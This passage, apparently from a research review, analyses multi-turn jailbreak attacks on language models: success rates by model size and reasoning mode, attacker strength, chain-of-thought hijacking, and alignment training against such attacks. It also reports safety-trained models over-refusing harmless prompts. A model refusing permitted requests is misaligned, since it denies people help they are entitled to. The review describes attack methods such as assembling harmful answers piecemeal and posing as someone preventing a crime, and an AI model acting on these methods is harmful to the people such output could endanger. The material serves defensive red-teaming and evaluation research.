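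*ADVERSA* is too small to settle much, since 4 successes in 15 runs gives a 95% interval of about 11% to 52%. The attacker model was also poor at conversation, because Owiredu-Ashley had trained it only on single-turn examples. In trial runs of 30 turns, it tended to drift from its aim after about 15 turns and began thanking the target for its insights. Even in the ten-round test, it refused three times to write an attack. The lack of late successes may therefore be due as much to a weak attacker as to resistant targets.

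### The Nova reversal

Conversations don't always make attacks more effective, and Amazon's Nova models are the most striking example. In the test by Conley and Chang, multi-turn attacks succeeded much less often than single prompts against all three. The last column of the table estimates the success rate per conversation, assuming that each contains 4.8 independent attacks, the average number across all the models.

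| Model | Single-turn ASR (%) | Multi-turn ASR per attack (%) | Difference (points) | Estimated multi-turn rate per conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | −34.74 | 81 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91 | 30.85 | −34.06 | 83 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | −26.16 | 33 |

The reversal may be partly due to how attacks are counted. If an "attack" is close to a single exchange, as it seems to be, the multi-turn rate includes opening messages that were unlikely to produce anything harmful. If success were counted per conversation, the reversal could disappear for Nova Lite and Nova Micro and nearly disappear for Nova 2 Lite. The estimates in the last column are on the high side because attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

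The prompts are the more likely reason the Nova models differ from the other 12. Counting can't explain the difference, since Conley and Chang used the same counting method for every model. Cisco chose the single-turn prompts partly for their high success rates. Across all the models, the most successful techniques included impersonation and light paraphrasing, and the most successful content types were hate speech, profanity and specialized advice. The multi-turn test covered a different mix of subjects, including murder, human exploitation and bomb threats. A model that is especially vulnerable to one of these techniques, or that readily produces profanity, could do badly on the single prompts and much better in the conversations.

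Conley and Chang don't give a cause, and their published figures don't show which prompts the Nova models failed. It is also possible that these models recognize harmful aims better with more context. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) had already found that protection against single-turn attacks doesn't guarantee protection against multi-turn attacks, or vice versa, and that identical content can succeed or fail depending on how the attacker structures it.

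The mismatch between prompt sets affects the other models too. It can contribute to GPT-5.4's 22-point rise as well as Nova Lite's 35-point fall, so neither gap isolates the effect of conversation.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Testers could separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of repeated attempts by keeping the requests, judge and number of queries the same and changing only whether the target model can see earlier turns. They could add a third condition to measure how much the attacker gains by learning from earlier replies.

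| Condition | History given to the target | History given to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | everything so far | everything so far |
| Fresh chats, with learning | none | everything so far |
| Fresh chats, without learning | none | none |

Comparing the first two conditions would measure the effect of the target's memory, and comparing the two kinds of fresh chat would measure the effect of the attacker's learning. The last condition would also show how often repetition alone produces harmful output.

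*When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) used a similar design for another purpose. In 200 sessions, it asked models the same questions in the same order, either in one continuous chat or in a new chat for each question, and counted recurring themes in the answers. Replaying the same attack messages in both conditions would make the comparison unfair, because a message such as "explain the second one" means nothing in a new chat. The attacker would have to write messages suited to each condition.

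Every reply should count toward the budget, including replies to harmless opening messages, because an attacker who starts a new chat for each attempt could use those queries to ask for the harmful content directly. In every condition, the judge should also assess all the replies to a request together, because it could otherwise miss an answer that the attacker collected in pieces.

Testers should report the success rate after each query, not just at the end. If the number of attempts alone explains the success rate, the curve for a single conversation should roughly match the curve for fresh chats in which the attacker learns from earlier attempts. If conversation weakens refusal, the conversation curve may start lower, while the attacker is still preparing, and then rise above the fresh-chat curve. If each refusal makes the next more likely, the conversation curve should flatten early,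 as it seemed to in *ADVERSA*.

The test would need more requests than most studies use. With 159 requests per condition and success rates near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is about 11 points if the samples are independent. Using the same requests in every condition or repeating each attack several times would reduce that margin.

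## Do larger models, or models that reason first, resist better?

A model's size poorly predicts how well it resists multi-turn attacks, but the evidence is too limited to rule out an effect. Reasoning before answering probably helps models resist ordinary attacks. In the best comparison, switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate from 88% to 43%. The benefit can disappear if the attacker targets the reasoning or can read it.

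### What ten models can show about size

Young compared model size with attack success in the TEMPEST test for ten models with 12 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlation was −0.12, on a scale from −1 (success always falls as size increases) through 0 (no overall trend) to +1 (success always rises). The p-value was 0.74, so if size and attack success were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 74% of the time.

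Young concludes that size does not predict resistance. But failing to find a trend among ten models is different from showing that there isn't one. For a correlation $\rho$ measured on $n$ models, the approximate 95% range is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}\rho \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right).$$

A correlation of −0.12 across ten models is consistent with a true correlation from about −0.70 to +0.55, so larger models could be much safer, much less safe, or about the same. It would take roughly 100 models to narrow the range to 0.2 on either side of zero.

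The result also depends heavily on individual models and on how size is defined. Young's published table gives a correlation of −0.08 for all ten models, slightly different from the reported figure, and +0.22 without Kimi K2 Thinking. Most of the models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text; Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its 1 trillion. Young reports no relationship with these active parameters either, but the same table gives a correlation of about +0.49, meaning that attacks tended to succeed more often against models with more active parameters. With ten models, that could also be chance.

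TEMPEST also succeeded too often to rank most of the ten models reliably. Six of them gave harmful answers to between 96 and 100 of the 100 requests, so their order depends on only a few requests. And the models come from eight developers, whose safety training may differ enough to hide an effect of size or make one appear where there is none.

### Larger and smaller versions of the same model

Comparing models from one developer removes some of those differences. The table shows attack success rates in percent. TEMPEST reports its rates per request and Cisco per attack, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

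| Family and test | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, TEMPEST | 20b: 78 | – | 120b: 73 |
| GPT-5.4, Cisco | Nano: 12.61 | Mini: 12.18 | GPT-5.4: 24.68 |
| Claude 4.5, Cisco | Haiku: 13.53 | Sonnet: 12.97 | Opus: 11.16 |
| Nova, Cisco | Micro: 30.85 | – | Lite: 28.87 |

Only the GPT-5.4 family shows a difference that is clearly too large to be due to chance. Its largest model produced harmful output about twice as often as either smaller version. The gap of 12 to 12.5 points exceeds the margin of error, which is about 11 points even if each conversation counts as a single attack.

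The 5-point gap between the GPT-OSS models is well within the margin of error of about 12 points. The larger model has more than five times as many parameters in total, but the two are closer in the number they use at a time, 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion. The Claude models rank in the order expected if size helped, but only 2.4 points separate the first from the last.

Models in the same family may differ in more than size, since a developer can train each one differently. Conley and Chang don't determine why GPT-5.4 produced harmful output more often than its smaller versions. The cause could be its size, its safety training, or a greater ability to do what the attacker asks.

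### When a weak model looks safe

An attack succeeds only if the model agrees to help and is able to. The success rate is therefore the product of two probabilities:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{gives a harmful answer} \mid \text{complies}).$$

Suppose a small model complies in 60% of conversations but gives a usable answer in only half of those, so its attack success rate is 30%. If a larger model complies in 35% of conversations but gives a usable answer in 95% of those, its rate is 33%. The larger model looks slightly less safe by this measure, even though it refuses far more often.

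A model's ability affects the outcome of an attack more when the conversation is long, because many multi-turn attacks require the model to build on its earlier answers. A weak model may lose track of the story or an earlier part of the task, or give an answer too muddled to use. The judge then records a failed attack, even though the model never refused.

This is a plausible explanation for Gemma 3 1B's low multi-turn rate in Cisco's test, but a less convincing one for GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, which are presumably much more capable.

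A model's limited capability doesn't protect against harmful output it can already produce, such as insults. Any protection it does provide may disappear in the next, more capable version. Testers can check whether a low attack success rate comes from inability by counting refusals separately from failed attempts to help, and by giving the model harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty. If the model fails those too, the low rate is weak evidence that its safety training works.

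### How much the attacker's strength matters

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, the most extensive study of attacker strength, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They first trained the 22 open-weight attackers to stop refusing. The 29 targets included closed models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which now have successors.

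For each pair, the study ran up to four attacks on 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 tries per request, and kept the result of the most successful attack. The HarmBench classifier judged the replies. Only one of the attacks, Crescendo, was multi-turn, and the study did not run it against the closed models. Every target also received the same safety instruction, so these aren't strictly baseline rates.

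More capable models were better attackers, and they were usually harder to attack as well. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. For an attacker with score $a$ and a target with score $t$, they defined the capability gap as

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The gap is positive when the attacker is more capable and negative when the target is. Their median fit across the targets, leaving out the Llama 2 models and Llama-3-8B, was

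$$\ln\frac{\text{ASR}}{1-\text{ASR}} = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79.$$

An attacker that scores 60% would succeed on about 65% of requests against a target that scores 40%, 31% against one that also scores 60%, and 8% against one that scores 80%. A model can therefore look robust only because the attacker was weak.

The formula also implies that an unchanged model can become less safe as attackers become more capable. Against a target that scores 87% on MMLU-Pro, the strongest attacker in the study, which scored 62%, would succeed about 4% of the time. An attacker that scores 85%, which recent open-weight models can reach, would succeed about 25% of the time. These figures are rough because MMLU-Pro scores depend on the test settings.

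In Young's test, DeepSeek V3.1 attacked itself, so there was no capability gap. The formula predicts a 31% success rate in that case, but Young measured 99%. Young used a different attack, different requests and a different judge, and did not give the targets Panfilov and colleagues' safety instruction. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting whether a success rate will rise or fall than for predicting the rate itself.

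Safety training can also outweigh capability. The fit leaves out four models, Llama-3-8B and the three Llama 2 models, which were much more robust than their scores would predict. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B had adversarial training. The Llama 2 models tend to refuse even some harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the usual trend.

MMLU-Pro doesn't measure everything that makes a model a good attacker. Attack success correlated more strongly with scores in subjects like psychology and philosophy than with scores in science and engineering, which may mean that persuasion matters. Training can also turn a weak model into a strong attacker, as it did with Park and colleagues' small attackers.

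### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, tested four attacker models that reason before they write. Each attacker received a general instruction and 70 harmful requests, and held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each request. Three judge models scored the replies from 0 to 5. Only a 5 counted as a success, meaning the reply gave detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

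The study's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score from at least one combination of attacker and target, so it doesn't measure how likely a typical attack is to succeed. The results for individual attackers and targets are more informative. Each appears to count a request as a success if any of the relevant combinations succeeded.

| Attacker | Requests with the top score (%) |
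|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.00 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86 |

| Target (selected) | Requests with the top score (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43 |
| GPT-4o | 61.43 |
| o4-mini | 34.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.86 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2.86 |

Qwen3 235B was a poor attacker because it often revealed its plan to the target and sometimes confused the roles and tried to prevent the attack. A knowledge test would probably not detect these faults. A tester who used only this attacker would have found all nine targets fairly safe.

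As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues also sent the 70 requests directly to each target. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate, 4.3%, compared with 90% in conversation. Much of that increase could come from extra chances, because the control allowed one reply and the conversations allowed 40 (four attackers with ten turns each). If all requests were equally likely to succeed, 40 independent tries at 4.3% would give a rate of about 83%.

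### Switching reasoning on

Reasoning can help the target too. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer, which gives it a chance to notice what a request is for. The table compares models with and without reasoning. Cisco and TEMPEST report attack success rates, while the developer xAI reports the share of harmful requests or tasks that the model carried out.

| Model and test | Without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
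|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, multi-turn attacks (Cisco) | 88.30 | 43.47 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, single prompts (Cisco) | 34.15 | 23.98 |
| Grok 4.1, single harmful requests (xAI) | 5 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1, harmful agent tasks (xAI) | 4 | 14 |
| Grok 4 Fast, harmful agent tasks (xAI) | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking (TEMPEST) | 97 | 42 |

The Grok 4.1 Fast result is the strongest evidence that reasoning helps. Conley and Chang used the same test for both versions and describe reasoning as a single setting. The programmer Simon Willison reports in *Grok 4 Fast* that the previous model, Grok 4 Fast, uses the same weights for both modes. If Grok 4.1 Fast does too, the fall of about 45 points comes from the reasoning mode rather than from different training. Reasoning helped more in conversation than on single prompts, where the rate fell by about 10 points.

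Part of the benefit may come from an added safety instruction. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company placed a reminder of its safety policy before every API conversation, and the model refused far more harmful requests because it reasoned about that policy. If Grok 4.1 Fast had a similar reminder during Cisco's test, the result measures how well the model uses a safety instruction when it can reason, rather than its baseline rate without one.

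Even with reasoning, Grok 4.1 Fast had the third-highest rate of the 15 configurations in Cisco's test, at 43.47%. Microsoft offers both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions and found problems with both. Its product page for the non-reasoning version, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, reports significantly higher jailbreak success than on the other models it offers. Its description of the reasoning version, *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, reports lower safety and jailbreak scores than for other models and describes a safety prompt that customers can't turn off. xAI has since released several newer models, which may behave differently.

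xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Grok 4.1 answered slightly more harmful requests with reasoning than without it, and carried out more than three times as many harmful agent tasks. These results don't contradict Cisco's, because xAI tested a different model, used its production system prompt, and included no multi-turn attacks. But they show that we can't assume reasoning will have the same effect on different kinds of tests.

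### Are the two Kimi models really the same?

Young calls the Kimi comparison controlled, with the same architecture, parameters and training data, and credits the fall from 97% to 42% to the reasoning mode. That is incorrect, because the two models were trained differently. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company trained Kimi K2 further to combine reasoning with tool use and to run with less precise numbers.

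The 55-point difference is far too large to be chance, so Kimi K2 Thinking did resist TEMPEST better. The improvement could come from reasoning before each answer, from other effects of the extra training, or from both. The ability to reason isn't enough by itself to make a model resistant, since Cogito 2.1, which Young also lists as a reasoning model, complied with 96% of requests.

### When reasoning makes a model less safe

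Kimi K2 Thinking did much worse in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), where an attack aimed at the reasoning stage succeeded on every HarmBench request tested. The attack also succeeded every time against three other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. TEMPEST wasn't designed to exploit reasoning, which probably explains much of the difference between 42% and 100%, although the two tests also used different requests.

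More reasoning didn't reliably protect against this attack. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini on a sample of 50 requests at minimal, low and high reasoning effort, and the attack worked best at low effort.

The result also depends on whether the judge reads the reasoning. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested small and medium-sized open-weight reasoning models (7 billion to 32 billion parameters). They varied each model's reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and gave it harmful requests with no multi-turn attack. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model had refused.

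Longer reasoning made little difference when the judge considered only final answers. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of the requests at every reasoning length. But resistance fell by 20% to 40% as the reasoning got longer when the judge considered only the reasoning. A model can work through harmful details before deciding to refuse, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. If each token has a chance of at least $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance over $L$ tokens is at least $1-(1-p)^L$, the same formula as for repeated attempts.

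Longer reasoning did help when the model had a clear rule to apply. Wu and colleagues also tested prompt injection, in which text the model is processing contains unwanted instructions. They told the models to ignore such instructions, and QwQ-32B did so about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. They suggest that longer reasoning helps less with harmful requests because those requests are often ambiguous. This fits xAI's finding that Grok 4 Fast refused more when it could reason about a written policy.

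These findings are compatible. Reasoning can help a model recognize an ordinary attack, especially if it has a clear policy to check the request against, but it also gives attackers another target and produces more text that may contain harmful details. Users can read this text in open-weight models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide it, as Wu and colleagues note. Final answers are therefore a better measure of harmful output for those companies' models, although attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its reasoning.

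## How far does alignment training lower the rate?

Training on multi-turn attacks can make a model much more resistant to them. In controlled tests on open-weight models, this training cut the attack success rate to about 1% when the test reused the scenarios from training. It often cut the rate by half or more against other attacks, but it barely helped against some strong ones. Ordinary safety training on single requests protects a model much less in conversation. Both kinds of training can make a model refuse more harmless requests.

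### Four ways to train refusal

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with good replies, usually refusals.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that such training usually relies on a fixed collection of preferences, so it lags behind new attacks.

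Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second model. For each request $x$, it takes a preferred reply $y^+$ and a rejected reply $y^-$ and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's current probability of giving a reply, $\pi_0$ is that probability before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The quantity falls as the model shifts from the harmful reply toward the safe one.

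Developers can also train a model to reason over a written safety policy before it answers. Working out which rule applies may help the model handle requests unlike any in its training. xAI's results for Grok 4 Fast also suggest that reasoning over a policy helps, though xAI put the policy in the prompt. There is little evidence on how much this training helps in long conversations.

A fourth approach rewards safe partial answers. *SaFeR-Steer* trains models to withhold harmful details and offer defensive advice instead of simply refusing. In one example, where a harmful request was split over four turns, the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B drifted from neutral advice to unsafe instructions, while the trained version kept refusing to give the harmful details. Partial answers are more useful to honest users than refusals, but an attacker may be able to collect several and combine them.

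### Why refusals learned on single requests may not carry over

In single-request training, every example is a harmful request followed by a reply, so the training contains no conversation histories.

*TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that good results on single requests don't by themselves guarantee anything about conversations. Two models can score identically in preference training even though one gives a harmful reply at every turn of a conversation and the other never does. The proof shows that preference training doesn't rule out this difference, but it doesn't show how often the difference occurs.

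Experiments suggest that conversation history weakens refusal. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures*, Li and colleagues found that models' internal states drifted steadily away from those associated with refusal as a role-play conversation went on. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations with a simulated user to a depth of 101. For much of the conversation after a depth of 30 to 40, about half or more of the user's messages were safe, but the model's replies became less safe near the end. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too.

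Wen and colleagues found that single-turn training can transfer poorly to multi-turn attacks. They alternated between training an attacker to disguise a harmful request in a single prompt and training a defender to refuse it while still answering harmless requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, this cut the success rate of one set of disguised single prompts from 36.5% to 2.3%, but the success rate of X-Teaming's multi-turn attack fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

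Part of the contrast arises because the researchers counted a multi-turn attack as successful if any of ten strategies worked, which keeps the rate high until every strategy becomes much weaker. But the success rate of individual multi-turn attempts also fell only from 50.7% to 43.0%.

The 2.3% may also be too low, because the model that judged those replies had supplied the rewards during training. With GPT-4o as judge, the success rate of TAP, a repeated-attempt attack, fell from 63.75% to 35.63%. That drop is smaller, but still much larger than the drop in conversation.

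### Do developers' priorities explain the gaps?

In Cisco's test of eight open-weight models, multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, depending on the model. Chang and colleagues attribute much of this gap to developers' priorities. They say Meta, Alibaba and Mistral put capability first and leave safeguards to whoever deploys the model, while Google and OpenAI are more concerned with safety. They inferred this from their results and from the developers' technical reports. Mistral, for example, acknowledged that its model "does not have any moderation mechanisms".

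The explanation is plausible, but the test included only one model from each developer, so it can't separate the effect of a developer's priorities from the effects of the model's size, age and training data.

The grouping also depends on which developer statements are considered. Chang and colleagues note that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious retraining less likely, while the reports from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not discuss safety or security. The average multi-turn rate is 51.7% for the first group and 86.2% for the second, but the first group includes Meta, whose model has a rate of 87.02%. The sample also has only seven models. Of the 35 ways to divide them into groups of four and three, 3 give a gap at least this large, so random labels would produce such a gap about 9% of the time.

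The choice of Google as the safety-oriented example is based on a small model, Gemma 3 1B. In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported success rates of 42.0% to 88.7% for seven other multi-turn attacks on the same model, with a mean of 62.3%. The same attacks averaged 59.9% against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 56.4% against Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-9B. Even for Crescendo, which both teams used, the rate for Gemma was 50.7%, compared with 23.90% in Cisco's test.

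Larger Google models don't support the claim. Gemma 3 12B complied with all 100 requests in Young's test, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the lowest share of safe replies, 15%, in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5, which suggests that results can also differ between models from the same company.

A developer's priorities probably affect how much safety training a model gets. But Cisco found only a correlation, and its main example of a safety-oriented model did no better than competing models under other attacks.

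### Training on multi-turn attacks

In controlled experiments, researchers run the same attack on a model before and after alignment training. If everything else stays the same, any difference in the rate of harmful output beyond chance comes from the training.

*Red Queen* (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, September 2024) is an early example, now mainly of historical interest. It introduced a scripted attack in which the user claims to be preventing someone else's crime, and used DPO to train three Llama 3.1 models on 11,200 examples of successful attacks paired with safe replies. The attack's success rate, with Llama 3 70B as the judge, fell from 37.9% to 1.3% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 50.2% to 0.1% for Llama 3.1 405B.

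These results are little evidence of how the models would handle other attacks, because the test conversations were new combinations of the same 40 scenarios and 14 kinds of harm that appeared in training. A model could do well by recognizing the scenarios. The effect also weakened when Jiang and colleagues added a similar amount of general preference data, with the 70B model's rate falling only to 26.0%.

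Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, let the attacks change during training. An attacker and a target model trained against each other for three rounds, in conversations of up to five turns. Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last turn works poorly because harm builds up over a conversation. Their method therefore judges an earlier reply by where it leads. It generates two alternative replies, $r$ and $r'$, to the conversation so far, $s$, and continues each conversation to the end. It then scores the two outcomes, $R$ and $R'$, for safety and helpfulness, and minimizes

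$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right]-\left[R-R'\right]\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ controls how far the model can move in one round. A reply that looks harmless but leads to a harmful ending becomes less likely.

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger training set, XGuard-Train, built from 30,000 conversations generated by the paper's own attack. Where an attack had succeeded, the researchers replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They trained three versions each of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B: one on general data alone, one with 14,000 of these conversations added, and one with SafeMTData added, an older set built from ActorAttack. This allows each training set to be tested against the attack it came from and against an unfamiliar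 one.

The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded. For Rahman and colleagues' study, the "before" figures are for models trained only on general data. GPT-4o judged the replies in both studies.

| Model and safety training | Attack | Used in training? | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, MTSA | MTSA's own attacker | yes | 74.5 | 23.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MTSA | Red Queen | no | 57.5 | 19.5 |
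| Zephyr-7B, MTSA | ActorAttack | no | 43.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XGuard-Train | X-Teaming | yes | 80.5 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XGuard-Train | ActorAttack | no | 44.0 | 18.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, XGuard-Train | X-Teaming | yes | 79.2 | 40.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, XGuard-Train | ActorAttack | no | 21.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeMTData | ActorAttack | yes | 44.0 | 8.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeMTData | X-Teaming | no | 80.5 | 49.1 |
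| Qwen-2.5-7B, SafeMTData | ActorAttack | yes | 21.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SafeMTData | X-Teaming | no | 79.2 | 77.4 |

Training lowered the rate in every row, but the improvement on unfamiliar attacks varied widely. MTSA transferred best, cutting the rate by about two-thirds or more on both attacks that were absent from its training. One of these, Red Queen, was not entirely new, because its attacker claims to be preventing harm, which resembles how MTSA's attacker learned to reverse the stated purpose of a request. For Qwen-2.5-7B, neither training set gave a clear improvement on the attack it had not covered. The percentages are consistent with a test of 159 requests, so the fall from 21.4% to 18.2% is only five requests, well within chance.

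A larger attack budget also removes much of the benefit. The 22.6% and 49.1% for Llama-3.1-8B come from the text of Rahman and colleagues' paper. The paper's table gives 52.2% and 93.7% for an attack with up to 50 plans per request and 10 turns per conversation. The lower figures probably come from the standard budget of 10 plans and 7 turns, though the paper doesn't explain the difference. The model trained on SafeMTData looked fairly safe against ActorAttack, which succeeded 8.9% of the time, but it produced harmful output for almost every request under a stronger attack.

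### Can training on single requests work after all?

Li and colleagues' TRACE, a training method unrelated to the attack of the same name, lowered the rate of harmful output under multi-turn attack without multi-turn training data. It trains on 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe and a harmful reply, and concentrates on the parts of a reply that matter most for refusal.

To find those parts, it compares the original model with a copy from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. For each token in the safe reply, $r_j$ is the log-probability under the original model minus that under the copy. TRACE then adds credit for what follows:

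$$G_j = r_j + \lambda G_{j+1}.$$

In "I cannot help", the word "I" means little by itself, but it gets credit for leading to "cannot". Tokens with a higher $G_j$ usually get more weight in training. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average multi-turn attack success rate after training was 43.55% without looking ahead ($\lambda = 0$) and 27.14% with it ($\lambda = 0.5$). The method also makes selected parts of the harmful reply less likely.

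The table shows average success rates over seven multi-turn attacks in October 2026. An attack succeeded if any reply in the conversation was harmful. GPT-4o-mini judged six of the attacks, and the HarmBench classifier judged the other. The third column gives the best result among seven other training methods, including supervised fine-tuning and DPO, that used the same 400 requests.

| Model | Before training (%) | Best other method (%) | TRACE (%) |
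|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3 | 53.1 | 26.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9 | 58.9 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4 | 49.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 47.1 | 54.7 | 34.4 |

The other seven methods did little to lower the average rate for Llama-3.1-8B, and five of them raised it. All seven raised the rate for Qwen-3.6-27B. Extra safety training on single requests can therefore make a model more vulnerable in multi-turn conversations.

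TRACE cut the average rate by more than half for the three smaller models but by only about a quarter for the largest. After training, X-Teaming still succeeded on 34.0% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 50.9% to Qwen-3.6-27B and 76.7% to Qwen-3.5-9B.

These figures warrant caution. Li and colleagues chose the method's settings based on how Llama-3.1-8B did on the same tests, so the test attacks influenced the training even though they were not in the data. The paper also appears to contain copying errors. It gives a fifth model, Qwen-3.5-27B, the same seven rates before training as Llama-3.1-8B, so the change for Qwen is unknown. For one rival method, six of the seven results are identical across two models.

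### The cost in harmless requests refused

Li and colleagues varied the strength of a training penalty meant to preserve Llama-3.1-8B's general abilities and measured how often the model refused harmless requests. For the measurement, they used XSTest, a set of prompts that includes safe questions that sound dangerous.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Average multi-turn ASR (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
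| Before training | 59.9 | 5.48 |
| TRACE, penalty setting 0.01 | 31.3 | 12.15 |
| TRACE, 0.05 (default) | 27.1 | 17.23 |
| TRACE, 0.1 | 25.6 | 22.93 |
| TRACE, 0.2 | 23.6 | 47.52 |

The mildest setting produced most of the safety gain. The strongest setting lowered the attack success rate by another 7.7 points, but the model then refused almost half of the safe prompts. More refusals don't necessarily make a model safer. Supervised fine-tuning doubled the share of safe prompts refused, to 11.22%, and left the average multi-turn attack success rate at about 60%.

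Common capability tests do not detect this side effect. With the default setting, refusals of safe prompts tripled, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by only 1.1 points. Jiang and colleagues likewise found little change in reasoning and instruction-following after their training, but they did not report how often the models refused harmless requests. This refusal rate matters when an attacker claims to be preventing harm, because honest people make the same claim.

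Alignment training can also make a model refuse far more harmless prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on single-turn attacks and cut their success rate from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. Refusals of harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%.

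The choice of training data can prevent much of this over-refusal. When Wen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without an attacker, using undisguised harmful requests, it answered 49.6% of harmless prompts that resembled attacks, down from 99.2%. With their full method, which disguised both harmful and harmless requests, it answered 96.8%. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) also notes that supervised training on multi-turn attacks usually needs a careful mix of helpful data to avoid excessive refusals.

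The evidence is mixed on whether the multi-turn training sets reduce general ability or increase wrongful refusals. Training on XGuard-Train left Llama-3.1-8B's scores on mathematics and general knowledge unchanged, but lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70% to 63%. Training on SafeMTData instead lowered it to 33%. Guo and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability. The text of their paper reports a 5.62% increase in wrongful refusals, which contradicts the improved XSTest scores in its table.

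### How much of the baseline does alignment account for?

None of these training studies ran the same attack on a model straight after pretraining and again after alignment, which would be the direct way to measure how far alignment lowers the rate. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because a model that has only been pretrained may continue the attacker's text instead of answering it. A fairer starting point would be a model that has learned to follow instructions but not to refuse.

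The closest available comparison is Rahman and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B trained on general data alone. Adding XGuard-Train to the training data lowered the model's rate of harmful output by 58 points under X-Teaming and 25 points under ActorAttack. These differences measure the effect of the extra safety data rather than of alignment as a whole, because the general data may also have taught the model to refuse some requests.

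These experiments are good evidence that alignment training lowers the rate, because each compares versions of one model under the same attack. However, most used models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and none tested a closed frontier model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in those models.

It is also uncertain how long the gains would last. Several of the attacks adapted to the trained model's replies, but no study trained a new attacker against that model. Feng and colleagues' results for other hardened models suggest that such an attacker would succeed much more often.

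## Does releasing the weights raise the rate?

Releasing a model's weights does not in itself raise the baseline harm rate, because the model stays the same. But anyone who downloads it can run it without the developer's filters or retrain it to stop refusing. On average, multi-turn attacks have succeeded more often against open-weight models than against closed ones, though nobody has measured how much of that gap comes from openness.

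### What changes on release

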